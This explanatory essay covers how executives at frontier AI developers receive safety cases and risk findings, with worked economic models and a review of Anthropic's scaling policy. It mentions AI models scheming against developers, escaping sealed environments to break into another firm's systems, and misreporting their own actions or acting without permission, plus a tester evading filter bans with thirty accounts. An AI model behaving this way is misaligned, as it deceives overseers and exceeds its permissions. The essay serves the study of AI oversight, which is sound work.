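# How executives at AI developers receive safety cases and internal risk findings

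## Safety cases, risk findings and the people who decide on them

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models, and employ people to test whether those models could do serious harm. The testers check, for example, whether a model can break into computer networks or usefully help someone build a weapon, and whether it tends to act against instructions and hide it. A small number of executives, rather than the testers, usually decide whether the company continues training a model, lets its own staff use it or sells it to the public. Those executives rely on what other people write down and pass up to them. How well this works depends partly on the documents and partly on who reads them, when they read them and how much power they have to say no.

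A risk finding is any internal result or warning that a model, product or practice may cause harm. Leadership means the executives who can approve, delay or stop training, internal use or release. It includes the heads of product and research as well as the chief executive.

### The parts of a safety case

The safety case, which AI developers borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, is the most demanding form in which a finding can reach leadership. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard engineering definition, under which the case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given application in a given operating environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it more briefly as an organised argument, backed by evidence, for the claim that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting.

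That definition has four parts. The claim, which Buhl and colleagues call the objective, states what "safe enough" means. In their sketch for an imaginary model, the risk becomes unacceptable once the chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people reaches one in ten million a year, though they expected early cases to use vaguer, qualitative claims. The argument breaks the claim into smaller claims that, if all true, make the main one true. The evidence is the test results, expert judgements and records that support the smaller claims. The context of use, or scope, specifies the model version, users, safeguards and time period the safety case covers.

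A safety case has to address the outcome, and the statement "we ran the best available tests" describes only a process. A safety case also assumes that the system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise. Both requirements go beyond compliance with a safety framework, the company-wide policy in which a developer sets capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards). Even a developer that stays below every threshold in its policy must give the reader a reason to think that the thresholds are in the right place.

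Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the possible arguments into four categories, which Buhl and colleagues adopted. A developer can argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it can be trusted not to cause one, or that other trustworthy AI systems have judged it safe. Buhl and colleagues expected the first safety cases to rest on inability, and expected that argument to stop holding as models improved.

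### A small case with a weak link

Suppose a company wants to sell a model that is good at programming, but its testers have found that the model could help a criminal break into a hospital's network. The safety team can no longer argue that the model is incapable of helping with such an attack, so it argues that safeguards make the model safe enough to sell.

| Part | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
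| Claim | Over the next twelve months, sale of the model will give criminals no significant help in attacking hospital networks | The three steps below |
| Context of use | Paying customers reach the model over the internet; the filter and the account rules stay on | Product specification |
| Step 1 | The filter refuses 99 of every 100 requests for such help | Testers sent 2,000 harmful requests and the filter refused 1,980 |
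| Step 2 | The company closes an account at the third refusal | Logs from a two-week drill |
| Step 3 | A person whose account the company has closed does not come back | The sign-up team's opinion that card checks are enough |

The summary for the chief executive reads: "The filter blocks 99 per cent of harmful requests, and we remove repeat offenders." Both statements are true and supported by tests, but the claim depends on step 3. If each harmful request has an independent one per cent chance of getting through, a person who leaves for good after three refusals has about a 3 per cent chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.99³). A person who can open thirty accounts has at least ninety tries, which raises the chance of at least one answer to about 60 per cent (1 − 0.99⁹⁰). The only support for step 3 is an opinion from a team that does not work on safety, about a matter that looks like billing.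 A reader can find the gap by asking how the claim would change if each step were wrong, but that is slow work for someone with ten other papers to read.

Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that relied on a poorly supported premise. The safety case argued that the model lacked the ability to do severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers had not intended. It assumed that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and concluded that an AI under similar oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do so. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evidence for this assumption was little more than a short paragraph of analogy. The paper gives two counterexamples that involved no stealth: the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which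 one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and the faulty software that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. Both were accidents, however, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage does weaken the premise, but it does not show that Gemini could have done anything comparable.

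The review took six people about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months for a single round of comments. The reviewers still could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the document in deciding to release the model or had meant it only as research. A chief executive does not have that much time to spend on a review. In a later paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) address what the reader of a safety case needs to understand. A good safety case used to be fairly good evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. Barrett and colleagues argue that time pressure and AI-written documents are breaking that link, because a text can now be coherent without anyone having thought it through. They propose a "Personal Understanding Statement", in which the decision-maker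 claims to understand enough for the decision at hand, supports the claim by showing an ability to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise, and lists what he or she does not understand. They have designed tests for those abilities but have not yet tried them on anyone.

### Other forms in which findings arrive

Much of what leadership learns about risk comes in smaller pieces, such as evaluation results. An evaluation result is a measurement, for example that a model completed 12 of 40 hacking tasks. Developers' policies typically provide for such tests during training and before and after deployment, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A result like this is of little use for a decision until someone explains what follows from it, as the argument in a safety case does.

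In a red-team memo, people whom the company asked to attack its own system describe what they managed to do. A single success disproves a claim that something cannot happen, but it does not show how often it would. An incident report covers an event that did take place, or a near miss that could have caused serious harm but did not. Incidents can reveal problems that tests missed. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described failures that the company's existing evaluations had not captured, which occurred during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer sets out the risks of its models and why it is going ahead. It can cover several models and kinds of harm at once, and a reader may have to search for the claim that the decision depends on.

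A risk finding can also be an objection from a member of staff, which may contain no measurements. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies after the company had dismissed them from its safety staff, where Wang had co-led the safety cases programme. They warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. This is one side's account of a dispute, but it is still a risk finding, because such dismissals could keep other findings from being written and no evaluation would have detected the problem.

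### One finding, from the tester to the board

Buhl and colleagues describe a three-stage process in which the developer produces a safety case, an internal or external party reviews it, and the decision-makers receive it. They suggest that, inside a company, a designated team would write the case, a separate team would evaluate and approve it, and leadership would then decide. Real companies divide the work in different ways, but the imaginary hospital case is enough to show the roles.

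A tester buys thirty prepaid cards, opens thirty accounts in an afternoon and gets back in each time the company shuts her out. This shows that step 3 of the safety case is false, and she writes a memo about it. She has no say over the release, but she chooses how plainly to word the memo and how severe a rating to give the finding.

The memo goes to the safety lead, who runs the team that wrote the case. The lead can decide what goes in the case, which could be a request for better identity checks, a rewritten step 3, or a line under residual risk (the risk that remains with the safeguards in place). The lead only advises on the release. The lead is also usually the first person who has to choose whether to escalate the matter, which means passing it to someone with more authority.

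A review group from outside the team then looks for flaws in the case. The group's power depends on the company's rules. If no model may go on sale without its approval, the group holds a decision right, the formal power to approve or block. If the chief executive may go ahead regardless, the group is only advisory. Buhl and colleagues urged developers to commit to the stricter rule, at least for future generations of models.

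The chief executive makes the decision or delegates it to another executive. The head of product also advises at this point, and usually already has a launch date. Unless the company arranges otherwise, the tester never sees the page the chief executive reads, and so cannot correct it.

The board of directors appoints the chief executive and can overrule or replace them. For an ordinary release, the board may just be informed, sometimes afterwards. Buhl and colleagues give the board as an example of a decision-maker that could instead receive the safety case directly. OpenAI, for one, describes a board committee that oversees safety determinations.

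### What was missing in 2024

Buhl and colleagues did not think that their process was ready to be relied on heavily. Nobody had an established method for writing a safety case about a frontier model, and experts disagreed about how much assurance the existing tests gave. Models with seriously dangerous abilities were a harder problem, because users kept finding ways around the safeguards and no one knew how to argue reliably that such a model was safe because it was under control or trustworthy.

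The remaining gaps were in the companies. Different functions had to write, review and challenge the case, and the review needed people who were both independent and well informed. Those qualities are hard to combine, because an internal safety team has more time and practical knowledge of the models than an outside ethics board but is less independent. Outside organisations could help, but there were few of them. Buhl and colleagues noted that even in older industries there was little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

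So they advised decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods were more reliable. In the same paper, they advised developers to start writing safety cases and to release no future generation of models without one that had passed review. This advice is consistent if executives treat a failed case as a reason not to release a model, but require more than a passed case before releasing one.

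Two years later the gaps were smaller but still there. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success at tasks) continues, but described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi picked out headings from the guidelines, including written dissents, approval by senior leaders, rules for escalation and a complete account of residual risk. He thought the list was good but not enough for a sufficiently advanced system.

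### Training, internal use and release

The question "Is the model safe?" is too vague to decide without specifying how the model will be used. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes three stages: research, in which the company trains and tests a model inside isolated computer systems; internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work; and external deployment to customers. A model needs a new safety review to move from one stage to the next. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how the model will behave, it relies on containment and monitoring. Once the model has wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behavior and on system-level controls.

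A single finding can therefore matter a great deal for one decision and hardly at all for another. The thirty accounts are a reason to hold back public release, but they are irrelevant to training and to internal deployment, where employees log in under their own names. A model that can get out of its sealed environment is a concern much earlier, because it can cause damage outside the company before a product launch. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that some of its models had escaped their sealed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

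In 2026 leaders held back on each of the three decisions. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had put off training its next model until at least January over safety and security concerns. OpenAI paused employees' access to its long-running model after that summer's failures, then restored limited access. The company also cancelled the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in tests had been less honest about its own actions than its predecessor and had continued tasks without asking permission.

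### Lost, disbelieved, outweighed

A warning can fail in three ways, each of which needs a different fix. They look the same from outside the company because the model goes on sale in every case.

A warning can fail to reach the person who decides even when nobody lies. The safety lead cuts forty pages to four, the thirty accounts become "some residual risk from repeat users", and the chief executive approves the release without having heard of them. OpenAI's September guidelines address one version of this problem, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected training run should pause automatically. The timer works for alerts, but it doesn't help when someone has softened a warning in a summary.

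A decision-maker may hear a warning but not believe it. For example, the chief executive reads about the accounts, the head of product replies that the tester knew how the card checks worked and that a real criminal would give up after two attempts, and the chief executive agrees. The head of product may be right, but an outsider without that knowledge could have tested the claim within a day or two, and nobody asked for one.

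A warning is outweighed when the decision-maker believes it but gives other aims priority. For example, a chief executive might accept the risk of launching without better identity checks because the checks will take six weeks and a rival launches in two. More evidence about the accounts would not have changed that decision. It may also have been defensible, if the harm was small enough and the drawbacks of delay large enough, which is why an outweighed warning is harder to judge than a lost one. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported such pressures at leading developers, where staff were urging top executives to pause while OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. It reported that the two companies also faced competitive models from Chinese start-ups and worried that agreeing to slow down together might break competition law. By November, some researchers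 there were accusing management outright of putting the race ahead of safety, according to an Axios report relayed by NV's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. Those researchers may not have been present when their leaders weighed the two.

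## Why a leader may ship after a sound warning

A company can release a dangerous AI model despite a correct warning from its own staff, even if nobody lies or miscalculates. Economists have built simple models of how warnings get lost, disbelieved or outweighed. Putting a few numbers into those models also gives a rough estimate of how much a given remedy would help.

### Loss between layers

Suppose a warning has to pass through four managers to reach the chief executive, and each passes it on with probability 0.8, whatever the others do. The probability that it arrives is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. None of the four is especially careless. Each stops one warning in five, perhaps because it looks minor compared with their other work. For 90 per cent of warnings to arrive, each manager would have to pass on more than 97 per cent.

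Sah and Stiglitz (1986) argued in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* that the way an organisation arranges its decision-makers affects how their individual errors combine. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) gives formulas for two reviewers of a business project, each of whom approves it with probability p. The project goes ahead with probability p² if it needs both approvals, and p(2 − p) if either is enough. At p = 0.8 these come to 64 and 96 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to warnings, where adding a second route helps more than slightly improving the first. If the tester can also write to a board member who reads 80 per cent of such letters, the chance that the warning reaches the top by at least one route rises from 41 to 88 per cent.

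These figures assume the managers make their mistakes independently. If all four stop the same fifth of warnings because everyone finds that kind awkward, 80 per cent of warnings get through, but none of the awkward ones do. A second route through similar people would not help, because they would stop the same warnings.

Some kinds of information may also pass through a hierarchy more intact than others. *Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* used questionnaires from 215 departments to compare two ways in which managers control staff. Control by results passed through three levels with little loss, while control of how people do their work was hardly consistent from one level to the next. The study concerned control from above, so it is weak evidence about warnings from below, but it is consistent with a count of failed tests reaching executives more intact than a tester's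 unease.

### Words from someone who wants a particular answer

The person sending a warning has preferences of their own, and the reader knows it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses this situation for cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that the sender can send without effort or penalty and the reader cannot check. In every equilibrium, a state in which neither side gains by changing its approach, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies. The reports can be more informative when the two sides want more similar things.

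Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* from an MIT course, gives a simple version. Risk is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The chief executive wants the level of precaution to equal the risk, and the safety lead wants it 0.1 higher. If the executive took the lead's figures literally, the lead would add 0.1 to each. The executive would learn to subtract it, the lead would add more, and exact figures would soon stop being informative. The lead can still usefully report whether the risk is "low", meaning below 0.3, or "high", meaning above it. The executive responds by setting precaution at the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the risk is exactly 0.3, the lead wants precaution of 0.4, which is halfway between those two levels, and so gains nothing by choosing the wrong word.

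The word "high" therefore covers everything from 0.3 to 1, and the executive cannot tell a moderate worry from a near certainty. When a head of product wants 0.1 less precaution than the executive, that person's "low risk" covers everything up to 0.7. Once the gap in preferences reaches 0.25, words carry no information.

Wolitzky notes that a message conveys no information when its sender wants the same yes-or-no answer whatever the facts. An executive who thinks the safety team would object to any release has no reason to change course when it objects to this one. That belief is enough to make the executive disregard a sound warning, even if the team is honest.

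A biased adviser can still make credible comparisons. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller earns the same from either, so he can credibly say which is better. This raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. By the same reasoning, a safety lead who always wants more work done could credibly say which of two flaws is worse. Wolitzky doubts that such results are robust, because a slight preference for selling one of the goods might determine which one the seller says is better.

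### Evidence that the writer can withhold

Test results differ from opinions because someone else can check them. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot misstate them. If the buyer can tell when something is missing, the salesman discloses everything. A salesman with the best possible result will show it, so a buyer who sees no result knows that it is not the best. A salesman with the second-best result then has a reason to show his, because otherwise the buyer would assume it was worse, and the same reasoning applies to each lower result.

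This changes when the buyer is short of time. If he can take in only three of the salesman's twenty facts, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the three most favourable. Milgrom's buyer assumes that every missing fact is no better than the worst one he has seen, so he is not fooled. A chief executive who reads three of twenty results from a team that wants approval should make the same assumption about the other seventeen, because an executive who takes the three as typical will overrate the AI model.

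Milgrom's buyer also knows how many facts there are. In a company, a team can leave an unwelcome test result out of its summary without the reader knowing that the test was run. If the company set the list of tests before anyone ran them, the reader could see which results were missing.

An executive who treats every omission as a bad result will sometimes be wrong. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) cites one study in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings, and another in which the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings.

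*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and checkable evidence as two ends of a range. Most safety cases contain some of each. In the hospital example, anyone could check the log of 1,980 refusals, but the sign-up team's view that card checks were enough was close to cheap talk.

### Two advocates or one neutral investigator

An executive who distrusts interested reporters can do better by assigning two people to argue opposite sides than by looking for one neutral investigator, according to *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999). *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains why. An outsider can verify a decision more easily than the evidence behind it, so the organisation has to reward investigators according to what it decides. If a neutral investigator finds a strong argument on each side, the two cancel, the organisation keeps to its current plan,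 and the investigator gets the same reward as for finding nothing. An investigator who has found one argument therefore does better to stop looking.

Suppose a search on either side of a decision has a 30 per cent chance of finding something. An investigator who searches one side moves the decision 30 per cent of the time. One who searches both moves it 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), because findings on both sides cancel out. The second search takes as much effort as the first but adds only 12 percentage points, so the organisation has to pay an average of 3.5 times the cost of one search to make doing both worthwhile. Two advocates, each rewarded only if the decision moves their way, will do the same two searches for a total of twice the cost of one. If each search has a 50 per cent chance of success, a second search doesn't make the neutral investigator any more likely to move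 the decision, so a reward for moving it won't get the second search done.

*Partisan Advocates* extends this work and finds that people who already favour one side cost less to hire than impartial ones. Beniers and colleagues argue for having the advocates work one after the other, so that the organisation can set the second person's reward based on what the first found. This is cheaper but slower. A dissent report follows the same order, since someone outside the team criticises the safety case after it is finished.

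Opposed advocates also help an executive who doesn't draw conclusions from what an advocate leaves unsaid. Beniers and colleagues cite a 1986 paper by Milgrom and Roberts, in which such a reader is more likely to learn the facts from several parties with conflicting interests, because one has a motive to report what another omits. The argument for advocates is weaker if one side has far more staff or controls the data that the other side needs.

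### When the leader believes the warning

Suppose the warning arrives and the leader believes it. In this invented example, a company has a model ready for sale, and the chance that it has a serious defect is 5 per cent before any review. The review flags 80 per cent of models that have such a defect and 10 per cent of models that do not. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 50 have the defect, and the review flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 without it. So 40 of the 135 flagged models, or about 30 per cent, have the defect.

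Delaying the release to repair the defect would cost the company $50m, while shipping a defective model would cost it $100m. After the flag, the probability of a defect was 0.296, so the company's expected loss from shipping was about $30m. The leader believed the report but shipped because that was cheaper for the company. A defective model would do $1bn of harm in total, including the company's own loss, so the expected harm from shipping was $296m, much more than the cost of delay.

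For delay to pay, the company's own loss from a failure must exceed $50m ÷ 0.296, or about $169m.

| Loss if a defective model ships | Expected loss after a flag | Cheaper choice | Chance of a defect at which delay pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40m | $12m | Ship | Never |
| $100m (the company) | $30m | Ship | Above 50% |
| $169m | $50m | About equal | Above 30% |
| $1bn (everyone) | $296m | Delay | Above 5% |

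The review in this example doesn't change the company's decision. Without it, the expected loss from shipping is $5m and the company ships. If the review flags a risk, the expected loss rises to $30m, but the company still ships. The review is valuable when everyone's losses are counted, because shipping and delay are equally costly at the 5 per cent starting risk, and either result would show which is better. A company that counted only its own losses would have no reason to pay for such a review, unless it wanted one for something other than this decision.

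Stronger evidence could still change the leader's mind. If a second, independent review with the same error rates also flagged a defect, the chance of one would rise to 77 per cent, high enough that a company with $100m at stake should delay. But a company with only $40m at stake would ship even if it were certain of the defect.

### Rivals, shares and launch dates

The leader in that example ships because other people bear most of the harm. Competition can lead to the same choice even when a disaster would be as bad for the leader as for anyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster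 with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e (enmity) measures how much a team minds losing.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each weighs two effects of cutting safety by a small amount, ε. The cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, where s is the safety level and e is enmity. The cut also adds a risk of ε/n, where n is the number of teams, that the team causes a disaster in a race it would have won anyway. These effects balance at s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, it ends in disaster 80 per cent of the time. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk of disaster falls to zero for two teams and to 60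 per cent for five.

More information makes the race more dangerous. When every team knows every capability, the strongest can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. For two teams with μ and e at 1, this raises the risk from 50 to 67 per cent. In the discussion thread *AI arms race*, a commenter objected that teams need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. To that extent, safety work raises a team's score, a possibility the model excludes. The objection is strongest for faults that customers would notice at once and weaker for rare or delayed dangers.

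In the release example, a rival would make delay more expensive. If coming second cost the company another $100m, delay would pay only if the company's own loss from a failure exceeded about $506m.

Owning shares does not by itself change how an executive weighs delay against failure. An executive who owns 1 per cent of the company bears 1 per cent of the cost of a delay and 1 per cent of the company's loss from a failure, so the executive's interests align with those of other shareholders but not with the public's. Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, however large the harm, and those who sell before a defect becomes known may lose nothing. The timing of sales matters more when a company is about to go public, as OpenAI and Anthropic were in 2026.

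A launch target can add directly to an executive's personal cost of delay. If the same executive would also lose a $500,000 bonus by missing the launch date, delay costs that person $1m, half of it through the shares. The executive then gains financially from delay only if a failure would cost the company more than about $338m, twice the original figure.

### When the safety case would take years

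In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that companies were unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if AI advanced quickly. He meant auditable arguments that a company's AI was very unlikely to cause human extinction or something comparably irreversible, with a total risk of perhaps less than 0.25 per cent over the company's lifetime. He put the chance of companies making such cases at under 20 per cent if, within four years, they built AI that outperformed top experts at virtually all intellectual work.

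Part of Greenblatt's argument is technical. A company would have to protect its model from theft by the most capable states, and he thought no company could do that in the time available without crippling its own productivity. It would also have to rule out scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. Even if all the evidence looked favourable, he expected to put the chance of scheming at about 3 per cent, which would still have to fall roughly twelvefold. Earlier AI systems might speed up the work. On optimistic assumptions, he estimated that they would add six years' worth of research, but five of those years would come from systems that needed safety cases of their own.

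A pause long enough to finish the safety case would probably last many years and make the company lose its place among the leading developers. Leaders who think their company is more responsible than its rivals can also argue for carrying on because they can use their models to reduce the danger from other companies' models. Greenblatt accepted this argument in many circumstances for companies that really are more responsible, but he expected less responsible ones to reason the same way. He thought companies would probably continue even if they believed they were imposing a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe a year, though some would stop if they believed the risk was above 50 per cent.

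These are one researcher's estimates. Anthropic and OpenAI held models back in 2026, which shows that leaders will accept some delay. But Greenblatt had already expected them to accept small delays, and these decisions do not test his claim about pauses that last for years.

### Reputation, liability and repeated dealings

In the release example, delay makes financial sense only if the company stands to lose another $69m. Damage to its reputation could cause that loss, since customers may leave and governments may withdraw contracts if they can trace the harm to the model. The loss is likely to be larger if they also learn that the company had a warning.

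Liability does the same through the courts. If the company has a chance q of having to pay for the $900m harm to others, its expected loss from a failure is $100m + q × $900m. Delay becomes the less expensive choice once q exceeds about 8 per cent, so fairly weak liability would have changed this decision. Liability would be a weaker deterrent against a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it has. It may also make managers reluctant to put warnings in writing, where a court could find them.

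Repeated dealings can make warnings more credible. *A Theory of Advocates* (Boleslavsky and Lewis, 2010) models a biased advocate who advises the same planner on a series of decisions. The planner learns how accurate the advice has been, which reduces the advocate's incentive to distort it. A safety lead could build credibility this way, but slowly. The review in the example flags 13.5 per cent of models, so a company with six releases a year would average less than one flag a year. If the company delays and alters each flagged model, it may never find out whether the original would have failed.

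### The cost of false alarms

Most flags in the example are wrong. A leader who overrides every flag will see nothing go wrong seven times in ten, and may conclude that the reviewers exaggerate. Delaying all 135 flagged models would cost the company $6.75bn, including $4.75bn for models with no defect. It would save the company $4bn and save everyone together $40bn. Delay can also deprive customers of benefits. If they would lose more than $246m worth while waiting for one flagged model, releasing it would be better even for everyone together.

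*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) describes a trade-off for committees that approve projects. Requiring more members to agree lets fewer bad projects through but rejects more good ones. Suppose the company has two independent reviewers, each with the error rates above. If either can stop a release alone, they stop 96 per cent of defective models and 19 per cent of sound ones. If both must object to stop a release, they stop 64 per cent of defective models and 1 per cent of sound ones.

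Across 1,000 models, delays and harm cost everyone a total of about $13bn if either reviewer can block a release, and $20bn if both must agree to block it. The company's own costs are about $12bn under the first rule and $4bn under the second. A company that designed the review to suit itself would therefore choose the second rule, which is worse for everyone else.

### What the models leave out

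In practice, leaders do not know that the chance of a defect is 30 per cent. A safety case may not give a number, and experts' estimates may differ by a factor of ten. A leader who wants to ship can then settle on a lower figure without feeling that they are trading safety for other aims. This makes it harder to tell whether a leader disbelieved a warning or believed it but gave other aims priority. Laboratory studies have tested whether people treat unwelcome news in this way.

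Besides shipping or delaying, leaders can limit the number of customers, switch off a feature or pay for another test. In the release example, a $10m change that halved the risk would save the company about $15m in expected losses, so even a leader who cared only about the company would make it. Many leaders care about more than the company. One who gave harm to outsiders even a tenth of the weight of the company's own losses would have delayed the release.

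The models also treat each failure separately, although one can cause another. Managers who have seen the chief executive ship despite several warnings have less reason to risk their standing over the next one. If each of the four then passes on 60 per cent of warnings instead of 80, only 13 per cent reach the chief executive, who may conclude from the fewer objections that the AI systems are getting safer.

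## Who decides under the developers' written policies

Most frontier developers publish a policy on severe risks from their models. These policies usually cover who writes up the risks, who criticises the write-up, who approves it and who is told afterwards. Nearly all leave the final decision with executives. They differ mainly in when someone outside management has to agree and whether anyone can reverse management's decision.

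A policy shows who may decide, but not how they do it. A chief executive can follow the policy while signing a risk report without reading it. Companies can also rewrite their policies, and Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023.

### Anthropic's two approvers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, took effect on 8 July. It centres on risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The company's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Other employees then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually also asks outsiders it trusts for comments. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. Those two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for training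 and release. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose directors.

Sending the comments along with the report helps prevent a warning from being lost when the report is edited. In the hospital example, the tester who opened thirty accounts could write a comment, and it would go to the chief executive and the board even if the safety lead had cut the finding from the report. The protection is incomplete because the policy does not stop anyone from condensing two hundred comments into a page, and the drafting team does not have to answer comments, although it would have to answer a dissent report.

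A finding that customers use a model for hacking might not belong in Anthropic's risk report at all. The company's policy has four capability thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems in a position to commit catastrophic sabotage, and one for AI that can automate research. A risk report must cover these four threats and may cover others, but Anthropic deals with many other harms under separate policies. A serious finding can therefore fall outside this procedure, and the policy does not specify who would decide about it.

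Anthropic also makes many decisions between risk reports. Its Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving development and deployment decisions in light of the company's risk assessments. If Anthropic determines that a model already in internal use could pose much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The next risk report must explain how the company decided to use the model and whether the decision still looks reasonable. Outsiders may therefore not see the reasoning until weeks after employees have started using the model.

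The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the two approvers. Both have to approve a report, so either could presumably hold it up. The officer's freedom to refuse would depend on how secure the job is, and the policy doesn't specify who appoints the officer or who can dismiss them.

### When the board and the Trust must agree

An executive may believe a warning and still want to go ahead because rivals' models already pose the same danger. Anthropic's policy sets special rules, in two steps, for this marginal risk argument.

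The first step applies when Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own impose a high level of risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with competitors. The report must then explain how competitors' models and safeguards compare with Anthropic's, and how the comparison affected the assessment. It must also describe the benefits of continuing, and what Anthropic has done to alert the public and press for regulation.

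The second step applies when the argument plays "a major role" in the decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer cannot then approve the report alone, and the board and the Trust must both also give explicit approval. No other clause gives the Trust a vote on whether to go ahead.

The policy does not specify who judges whether the comparison with other companies' models plays a major role in a report. If a report argues mainly that the safeguards work and adds that rivals sell similar models with weaker ones, management could call the comparison supporting evidence and approve the report without a vote. Executives who want to avoid a vote have a reason to present it that way. Two other commitments make this harder. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models, and the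 board and the Trust receive the report either way. A trustee who thinks the report relies mainly on the comparison can object, but by then the two executives have already approved it.

### Outside review at the Trust's request

Since version 3.2 of the policy took effect on 29 April 2026, the Trust can require an external review of all or part of a risk report, must approve the choice of reviewers, and receives regular briefings.

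The reviewers must know how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead. Neither they nor their superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. Their organisation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its income or reputation. Between them, the reviewers see the whole report, except anything Anthropic has a legal reason to withhold, and assess its reasoning, its conclusions and the cuts in the public version. They may publish what they like within confidentiality rules, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. The Trust can also ask for a private review.

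Anthropic sends the report to the outside reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks the reviewers to comment within 30 days. Their comments can therefore arrive up to 37 days after the directors receive the report, by which time the chief executive has normally approved it. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the outside review before the board and the Trust begin theirs. A harsh review does not suspend a decision, but it can embarrass the company, worry its staff or persuade the directors to intervene.

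Unless someone requests an outside review, Anthropic has to commission one only if the public version of the report omits so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions, and the report covers a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is a plausible cause of much of the increase.

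The second test may soon matter. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story from November 2026, reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This alone does not meet the test, which covers AI capabilities as a whole. The test also requires a doubling over the fastest pace sustained without much help from AI, across at least three generations of models. Version 3.4 added that steady overall progress does not count, even if AI is offsetting a slowdown that has other causes.

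Anthropic itself determines whether a model has crossed this threshold. The Trust can request an outside review even while management maintains that the models are below it.

### The promise that version 3.0 dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, replaced that commitment with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the second list if other companies do not.

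Anthropic reasoned that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

What remains is a set of promises that depend on competitors:

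| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
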